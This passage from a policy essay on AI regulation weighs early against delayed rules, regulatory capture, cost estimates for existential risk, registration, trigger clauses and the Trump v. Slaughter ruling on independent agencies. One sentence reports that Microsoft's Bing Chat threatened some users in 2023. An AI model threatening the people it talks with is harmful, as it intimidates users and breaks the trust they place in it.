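Sunstein also recognized that precautions can be irreversible, because they involve the kind of sunk costs that Pindyck described. Regulators may therefore face irreversible losses whatever they do, and still have to compare those losses. The principle justifies some sacrifice to preserve flexibility but doesn't establish which choice preserves more of it.

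With AI, "freeze the status quo" could mean holding back the technology, as Acemoglu and Lensman would, or holding back new laws, as Rinehart would. A law meant to preserve options can itself be hard to revise. Sunstein finds an implicit understanding of option value in the National Environmental Policy Act, but Congress was very slow to amend that act.

Some choices carry serious risks on only one side. Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* argues that offshore oil drilling could do catastrophic and irreversible damage, while saving energy would make some of the wells unnecessary at no appreciable risk. The same reasoning supports cheap, limited AI rules, but it doesn't help much with a licensing system or a ban, which could also do lasting damage.

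Sunstein's second principle calls for special precautions against the worst outcomes when a catastrophe is possible. His reasons are that people tend to underestimate how much a catastrophic loss should count, even when its probability is low, and that sometimes nobody can assign a probability at all, so regulators face what economists call uncertainty instead of risk. But where both choices could end in catastrophe, concentrating on the worst case has the same problem as minimax regret.

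### Do the costs of delay grow faster?

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives a factual reason to think the two mistakes are unequal. When systems are closely connected, the harm from delay often multiplies, as it does early in a pandemic, while the harm from early action tends only to add up. Waiting can then do orders of magnitude more harm than acting early. The paper's example of early action is requiring extra guardrails after a worrying safety test result.

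If a harm doubles every week, it is 16 times as large after four weeks, while four weeks of a precaution are only four times as burdensome as one. The worked example leaves out this kind of growth because it treats L as a fixed amount. If L grew with every year of delay, the break-even point would come closer as time passed.

But whether the paper's claim applies depends on how closely AI systems are connected to one another and to the rest of society, and on whether one failure sets off others. Some harms may be contained, such as those from a faulty hiring tool that one company uses. The harm from a captured rule can also compound if the protected firms use their extra profits to gain more political power and win more protection.

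Opponents of early regulation rely on a different asymmetry. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the scholar McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case against the current regulation of AI for existential risks." He considers the benefits of AI certain and substantial, whereas there is no consensus that it poses an existential risk. On this view, regulation aimed at that risk should wait until regulators know more. But an uncertain loss can be large enough to outweigh a benefit that is certain, and a lack of consensus about a risk doesn't make its probability zero. McGinnis's argument would be much stronger if regulators could be sure they would still have the power to act once they knew more.

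*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) observes that different interest groups promote each principle in the debate over AI. Neither principle is much use to a legislature until it is applied to a particular rule, because the harm a mistake does depends on what the rule does. Precaution can also serve private interests. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* notes that critics have called precautionary regulation a tool of trade protectionism, which would make it a form of capture.

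### Can a large enough loss win any argument?

Anyone can make the worked example favor acting early by choosing a large enough L. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, a forum post, comes close to doing this. It lists drawbacks of weak rules, including slower progress and the possibility that legislators will lose interest in passing stronger ones. It concludes that the reduction in extinction risk "easily justifies the cost" of slower progress. If extinction is bad enough, the same could be true of almost any rule that lowers the risk at all.

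The economist Charles Jones tried to put a limit on the loss in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), starting from what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death. Standard estimates imply that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US output per head. If the danger falls within the next 20 years, spending 5% of national output a year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases Jones modeled, spending at least 1% a year was justified, even if future generations were given no weight. He told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that people don't need to think the probability is 90% before they act.

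Jones's figures fit into the worked example. If avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth a year of output, then the death of everyone would be a loss of about 100 years of output. Suppose a captured rule costs one unit a year, equal to 0.1% of annual output, or about $30 billion for the United States. Extinction would then be a loss of 100,000 units, and an early rule with an expected cost of 10 units would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 10,000.

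Measured in the same way, a disaster that did $1 trillion of damage would be a loss of about 33 units, far below the break-even loss of 417, so it wouldn't justify a rule that might cost $30 billion a year once captured. The same disaster could easily justify a reporting duty that would cost $100 million a year if captured, because the loss would then be 10,000 units. Such a duty would be worthwhile even if it prevented just over 3% of the loss instead of 80%. So even for a disaster of fixed size, the answer depends heavily on how much the rule would cost if companies captured it.

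Nobody can measure a change of one in 10,000 in the risk of extinction, so nobody can show that a rule lowers the risk by that much, or that it doesn't raise it by the same amount. Laufer and colleagues' model of weak safety standards describes one way a rule meant to make AI safer could make it less safe. When the stakes are this high, the size of the loss matters less than whether the rule makes the loss more or less likely.

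A very large L also may not favor early action if acting early could itself cause the loss. Suppose a captured rule has a 1% chance of causing L by itself. Since half of early rules are captured in the example, acting early adds 0.005L to the expected cost. The net saving falls from 0.024L to 0.019L, and the break-even loss rises to about 526 units. If the chance were 4.8%, the added expected cost would cancel the saving. Above 4.8%, waiting would be better however large L was, and its advantage would grow with L.

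Jones's results therefore support spending a lot to reduce the danger from AI, but they don't show that any particular rule would reduce it. They also don't show that the rule would be the best use of the money, since a government might save more lives by spending it on something else. A convincing argument for an early rule needs evidence that the rule would work and some reason to think capture wouldn't make the danger worse.

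### Disagreements about facts and about values

Much of the dispute is about facts. Evidence could in principle show how often early rules are captured, how long captured rules last, whether they would make AI companies more powerful, and whether those companies will be able to block safeguards. Two people who care equally about the future could reach opposite conclusions because one expects a captured rule to be repealed within ten years and the other expects repeal to take a century.

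We have better evidence on how long rules last than on whether safeguards could be blocked permanently. People have to rely on judgment for the second question, and their judgments may reflect how much they already trust companies or governments.

Even if everyone accepted the same probabilities, people would still disagree about how much weight to give future generations and whether society should accept a probable moderate loss to avoid an unlikely disaster. Choosing between expected loss and minimax regret partly means choosing how cautious to be. Jones's calculation narrows the disagreement about future generations, since it supports large spending without giving any weight to people who haven't been born yet.

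People also disagree about what makes a loss irreversible. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) points out that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because nobody can go back in time. He distinguishes two more useful meanings. Economists think of irreversibility as a loss of flexibility, which has a price. Environmental ethicists think of it as the loss of something different in kind, such as a species, that money can't replace.

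The second meaning is harder to fit into a break-even calculation. Someone who thinks of people's control over their own government in this way may refuse to put a number on its loss, and may want safeguards even if the expected cost is high. But someone with the same view could oppose an early licensing law just as strongly if they believed it would leave a few companies permanently in charge.

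## Can AI rules be written so that either mistake can still be corrected?

A legislature has options besides a licensing system and no law at all. It can start with a light duty, set a date on which a rule ends, or pass a rule that takes effect only if AI becomes more dangerous. Supporters of these designs hope to keep captured rules easy to remove and safeguards easy to adopt. The two aims can conflict, because companies can use an easy way of removing captured rules to end the safeguards that restrain them.

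### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose that governments prepare to regulate without yet doing much of it. They start from four assumptions:

- AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did could really arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, what risks and benefits it will bring, or how best to manage them.
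- A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Institutions capable of that oversight take years to build, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

One proposal is that governments should avoid heavy AI rules for now and build up their ability to regulate well later. The plan is "radical" because its proponents would spend almost unlimited money and political effort on it. They would fund a program with a 95% chance of achieving nothing if it had a 5% chance of making the arrival of advanced AI go better. They want to avoid slowing innovation, and they think their measures would hardly affect it.

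Several of the measures give governments information. Companies would publish some facts about their models and confidentially report more sensitive ones to a federal office, and auditors would later check their safety plans. Winter and Bullock estimate that a similar federal reporting rule, proposed in 2024, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They also want federal protection for employees who report serious dangers, even if the company has broken no law. California's SB 53 gives its extra protection only to employees whose work involves catastrophic risks.

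Other measures would make the government more capable. Congress would write into law, and give more money to, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests advanced models. Its British counterpart gets about ten times the center's current funding. Agencies could hire AI experts more easily and call on a reserve of outside specialists in an emergency. New security standards would make models harder to steal, which matters because a government can't control a model that a foreign rival has already copied.

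Winter and Bullock also want Congress to decide on a federal policy before it overrides state laws. Only 27 bills became law in 2023, so they doubt Congress would reverse a broad ban on state AI rules or soon replace those rules with federal ones.

One of the four objections they answer is that a government with the tools to regulate will look for reasons to use them, and so regulate too soon. They reply that reporting duties and expert staff are hard to abuse, and that elected officials can supervise the agencies. Another objection is that flexible rules give the public less say. They accept this, but think an unprepared government is more likely to resort to something much less democratic, such as taking over AI development in a crash program like the Manhattan Project.

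Governments might also use new powers to entrench themselves or punish enemies. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their plan. They cite a dispute in which the Department of War seemed to use powers intended for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its position in contract talks. They also reject the view, held by some people, that private bodies could govern AI without much help from the state. They argue that such bodies can't force an unwilling company to comply, and that the two best-known proposals for private regulation both rely on a competent government office to oversee the regulators.

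The plan limits the damage from capture, because a company gains little from a duty to send emails and has little reason to defend one against repeal. The plan's effect on later safeguards depends on whether the government can use what it has built.

### Capacity that opponents can block

None of the four objections concerns AI-empowered actors who stop a prepared government from acting. Winter and Bullock assume that oversight is inevitable, and they think a strong response may also become inevitable once severe risks appear. But a government can fail to act even when it needs to. For example, if a well-staffed testing office tells Congress that a model is dangerous, 41 senators can still block a bill to address the danger. Leaving out emergency powers makes such a failure more likely, because the government would have to pass a new law during a crisis or rely on a broad reading of an old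 one.

In the invented example of Callander's race, the chance that a government both knew the right rule and could still pass it never rose above 25%. If better capacity let the government learn twice as fast, that chance would reach 50% after five years. Even then, a government that waited until the tenth year would have no chance.

Opponents can also take the capacity away. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* cites the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 for nonpartisan technical analysis and stopped funding in 1995. Congress can shut down an office by withholding its yearly funding, which wouldn't remove a duty on companies.

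Bullock (2026), restating the argument in July, gives one reason companies might not resist. If the public suddenly demands regulation, companies may prefer a government that can write a competent, targeted rule. That gives a company reason to cooperate if it expects some rule to pass whatever it does, but not if it can stop every rule. Radical optionality therefore helps a government that doesn't know what to do more than one that knows but lacks the votes.

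### Rules that produce evidence

Information can also affect the votes if it reaches the public. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a lack of evidence is a reason to pass some rules immediately. It distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a required nutrition label is process regulation. Weak evidence can be a good reason to delay substantive rules, but it makes process rules more useful.

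In their view, people who simply wait will get biased evidence. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are hard to study in a laboratory, and a technology can look safe until its first disaster, as the space shuttle Challenger did for nine launches. Companies also have a reason not to investigate, because lawyers warn them that an opponent could use a written record of a danger in court.

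Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for process rules, including registering models, assessing risks inside and outside the company, documenting the use of computing power and reporting incidents. Courts could also compare a developer's safety documents with those of its peers, which would give companies a reason to keep up with best practice. By Casper and colleagues' count, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 goals by February 2025, and the United States had adopted one, a government institute to study AI. California and New York have since passed laws that cover several more.

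When critics complain that these duties are a burden, Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to carry out the most demanding ones. This is less reassuring for small developers, because the law might require them to do whatever their largest rivals already do. Casper and colleagues also accept that the information could lead to stricter rules, but only if it persuades policymakers. Someone who thinks, as Tabarrok does, that fear produces bad laws will still worry.

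Even so, captured process rules should be among the easier ones to undo, and they could make a later safeguard easier to pass. If companies have to publish incident reports, nobody has to leak them the way a paralegal leaked the tobacco documents. Confidential reports would help much less, because officials see them but voters don't.

### Registration as an off-switch

Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that the debate has focused too much on the content of AI rules. In her view, governments also need the basic legal systems that make rules work, such as the registers they keep of companies, cars and pesticides. She points out that the United States has no such register for AI models.

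Under a plan that Hadfield and two colleagues first proposed in 2023, developers would have to register their most advanced models before offering them in the country. They would disclose in confidence how large each model is, what data they trained it on, how they tested it and what they know about its dangers. They wouldn't have to meet any safety standard. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new hire may legally work. If one developer found a dangerous ability that others had missed, the government could suspend the registration of similar models and quickly stop their sale.

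Hadfield also proposes registering AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. An agent might sign contracts, hire people and set prices, and anyone it harmed would need to know whom to sue. Her third proposal is the market in licensed private regulators that she devised with Jack Clark. The government might require, for example, that a model not make it easier to build a biological weapon. These firms would then work out the technical requirements and compete for developers' business.

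Registration addresses the blocking problem better than a testing office does. Once the register exists, an official can suspend a model without asking Congress for a new law, so opponents have to stop the official or repeal the statute. Registration also makes enforcement harder to escape, because customers do much of the checking. But how the power is used depends on the official who holds it. One who is friendly to the industry may never suspend a model, and a vindictive one could use the power against a company that had annoyed the president.

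A register can also be captured. Hadfield recounts how medieval guilds and the early trading companies used registration to exclude outsiders and share the profits with the ruler. A legislature could reduce this risk by requiring the register to accept any model whose developer has fully disclosed the required information, and by allowing suspension only for stated dangers. The private regulators have a similar weakness, since they might compete for customers by being lenient. The government is supposed to prevent this by withdrawing the licenses of lenient regulators, but that again requires an official willing to act.

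### Sunset, review and trigger clauses

Legislators can also write the means of correction into the law. The main ways to do this differ in what happens if the legislature later does nothing.

| Design | If the legislature does nothing | Undoing a captured rule | Having a safeguard when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The rule ends | Easier | Harder, since the safeguard also ends |
| Scheduled review | The rule continues | Slightly easier | Little change |
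| Trigger clause | The duty begins if the condition is met | Easier before it begins | Easier, if someone declares the condition met |
| Power delegated to an agency | The agency decides | Easier if its leaders want to | Easier if its leaders want to |

If a federal statute has a sunset clause, 41 senators can make it expire by blocking a vote on renewal, even if they don't have the votes to repeal it. This makes it much easier to remove a captured rule, but also a sound one.

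Romano and Coffee disagree about whether the industry would control such renewals. If the industry has much influence, sunsets could remove the wrong rules, because its lobbyists would support renewing captured rules and oppose renewing safeguards. For example, if captured rules were renewed 80% of the time and safeguards 60%, then after three renewal dates 51% of the captured rules would still be in force but only 22% of the safeguards.

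A legislature could avoid some of this by putting sunsets only on provisions that the industry would want to keep, such as a limit on the number of licenses. Preemption is another good candidate, because if a ban on state AI laws expires, the states get their powers back without anyone passing a bill.

Scheduled reviews are less likely to undo sound rules, but also less likely to remove captured ones. They force officials to look at the evidence and may attract some press coverage, but reformers still need the votes to change anything. The EU AI Act requires reviews and lets regulators update some details. Winter and Bullock note that its core definitions are much harder to change, including the decision to regulate models rather than the companies that make them.

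Delegating more decisions to an agency would help correct AI rules faster. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in the summer of 2024, would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. By January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a leading model, R1, and had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model it was built on. An agency could have changed such a threshold within a few months, while the legislature would have needed a new bill.

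### How a trigger clause would work

With a trigger clause, lawmakers agree on a duty now, but companies don't have to comply unless a stated condition is met. Winter and Bullock recommend such rules for flexibility. They may also be easier to pass, because companies will fight less hard against a duty that might never apply. If the danger appears, the law is already in place, and opponents need enough votes to repeal it, whereas 41 senators could have blocked it from passing. A badly designed duty is easy to remove before the condition is met, because nobody has invested in compliance yet.

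In the earlier break-even example, acting early was worthwhile if the permanent loss was above 417 units. A perfect trigger would bring the rule into force only in the 10% of cases where society needs a safeguard. The expected cost would then fall from 10 units to 1, and the break-even loss from 417 to about 42.

Real triggers will make mistakes. If a trigger misses half of the real dangers and goes off in a tenth of the cases without danger, the break-even loss is still only about 117 units. But an immediate rule prevents twice as much of the loss, and it becomes the better choice once the possible loss exceeds about 717 units. An unreliable trigger therefore suits moderate dangers better than the worst ones.

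The condition also has to be measurable. Training cost and computing power are easy to measure, but the DeepSeek case shows how quickly they can stop being a good guide to what a model can do. Casper and colleagues think a crude threshold is acceptable for a process rule, where a mistake means some unnecessary paperwork, but a substantive rule needs more careful analysis. A condition based on dangerous abilities would reflect the risk more directly, but officials would need the developer's cooperation to test for them. Companies that help write the law might also set the condition so high that no model ever meets it, then tell legislators that AI is already regulated.

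A trigger doesn't end the political fight either. A start date works like a simple trigger, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties days before they were due to begin. Companies have the strongest reason to lobby when a duty is about to apply to them, but the advantage of a trigger is that they then have to win a vote to stop it.

### Who could declare a trigger met?

A developer has a reason to deny that its model is dangerous, so the law needs someone independent to decide whether it is. Congress used to create independent commissions for such work. Their members served fixed terms, and the president could remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty.

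In March 2025 President Trump fired two Democratic members of the FTC, including Rebecca Slaughter, without alleging wrongdoing. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), decided 6 to 3 on June 29, upheld his power to do so. The decision overruled the 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains.

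The reasoning covers most of what an AI regulator would do. The majority held that the FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, sues companies in court or decides cases against them itself. The people who run such an agency must therefore answer to the president, who can remove them at will.

The decision left some questions open, including whether the Federal Reserve is an exception because it resembles the early national banks. An opinion article in The Korea Times (2026) points out that an AI agency could not claim that kind of history. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that, on the same day as the decision, the Court ruled against the administration because it hadn't let a Federal Reserve official argue her case before Trump fired her.

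The majority also said that Congress may create independent bodies to help with its work, and it distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature." So Congress could probably set up an independent office to test AI models and publish the results. It is much less clear that the office's finding could bring a duty into force.

The closest precedent is a trigger clause in a 1985 budget law. If the deficit was projected to exceed a target, the Comptroller General, an official whom Congress can remove, worked out spending cuts that the president then had to make. The Supreme Court struck this arrangement down in 1986 because an officer under Congress's control was carrying out the law. The *Slaughter* majority relied on that decision to explain what counts as executive power. Under the budget law's fallback, Congress would vote on the cuts. An AI law with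 that fallback would lose the main advantage of a trigger, since opponents could block the vote.

Congress could instead define the condition in the statute and let judges decide whether a developer has met it. State attorneys general could sue a developer that met the condition and ignored the duty. Judges don't depend on the president for their jobs, but a lawsuit can take years, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. States could also create independent agencies, because *Slaughter* concerns only the federal government. Winter and Bullock doubt that most states could handle sensitive technical reports securely, and a federal preemption statute might stop states from trying.

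### What the decision does to reversibility

Agency rules will probably become easier to undo. A new president can replace the leaders of a captured AI agency in the first week and tell their successors to repeal its rules. The agency would still have to follow the usual procedures and give reasons that satisfy a court. But a president who dislikes a safeguard can do the same, so the change also makes good rules less secure.

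The power to make the rules may be harder to take back. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the U.S. Supreme Court's decision but warned of a "ratchet effect." Congress can give an agency power by a simple majority, but it will probably need enough votes to override a veto if it later wants that power back. A Congress that creates an AI agency therefore can't count on limiting it later. This matters less when the agency's power is narrow, which is another reason to prefer registration and reporting to a general power to regulate AI.

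Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the other protections of independence will also lose force. A president can get around a rule that both parties must have seats by firing one party's members, and can end a seven-year term after a few months. AEI's *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* is less concerned about removal, which it treats as only one part of independence. It stresses that independence lets a government make believable promises. Without independence, firms may hesitate to make large investments that a policy change could ruin. The Korea Times article goes further, claiming that a bad regime is better for the AI industry than an unstable one. That may be true for investors, but the public has reason to fear a captured rule that is stable.

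### Callander's remedies

In April 2025, Callander suggested two ways to keep the industry from winning the race. The first was to create an independent AI agency early. A commentary in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, concludes that *Slaughter* has since ruled out that option at the federal level. That leaves a choice between an agency that the president controls and a larger role for private regulators. In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, Freedman sees this as an opportunity for independent verification of AI systems, a model promoted by Fathom, the organization he runs. Private verifiers would be one step further from the president, but if a federal office licensed them, the president would control that office.

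Independence from the president never guaranteed that an agency would avoid capture. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, was an independent agency. Gorsuch's opinion describes how William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case, got his job. Humphrey had close ties to northwestern lumber companies, which had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation. President Franklin Roosevelt fired him, and the Court ruled the firing unlawful after Humphrey had died. The law that shielded commissioners from political pressure therefore also protected a commissioner who was friendly to the companies he regulated.

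An early agency would still be useful for collecting information and enforcing simple duties. It would also leave a later government with trained staff and a legal basis for acting. But it can't reliably resist both the industry and a president who sides with it.

Callander's second remedy is to shape the industry so that it has less political power. A government might, for example, block mergers between AI developers or stop them from buying the companies that supply their chips and computing power. Insurers, small developers and businesses that buy AI services might then oppose the largest AI companies, as carmakers did over leaded gasoline.

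Unlike a sunset or an agency, this remedy helps correct both mistakes. A weaker industry is less able to defend a captured rule or to block a safeguard.

Breaking up large AI developers or blocking their mergers has drawbacks. A larger number of developers might employ more voters in more districts, which Callander identifies as a source of political strength, and regulators would have more companies to watch. A breakup is also hard to reverse if it proves to be a mistake. Blocking a merger is simpler than breaking up a company that already dominates the market, which can take many years in court, so this remedy too becomes harder the longer a government waits.
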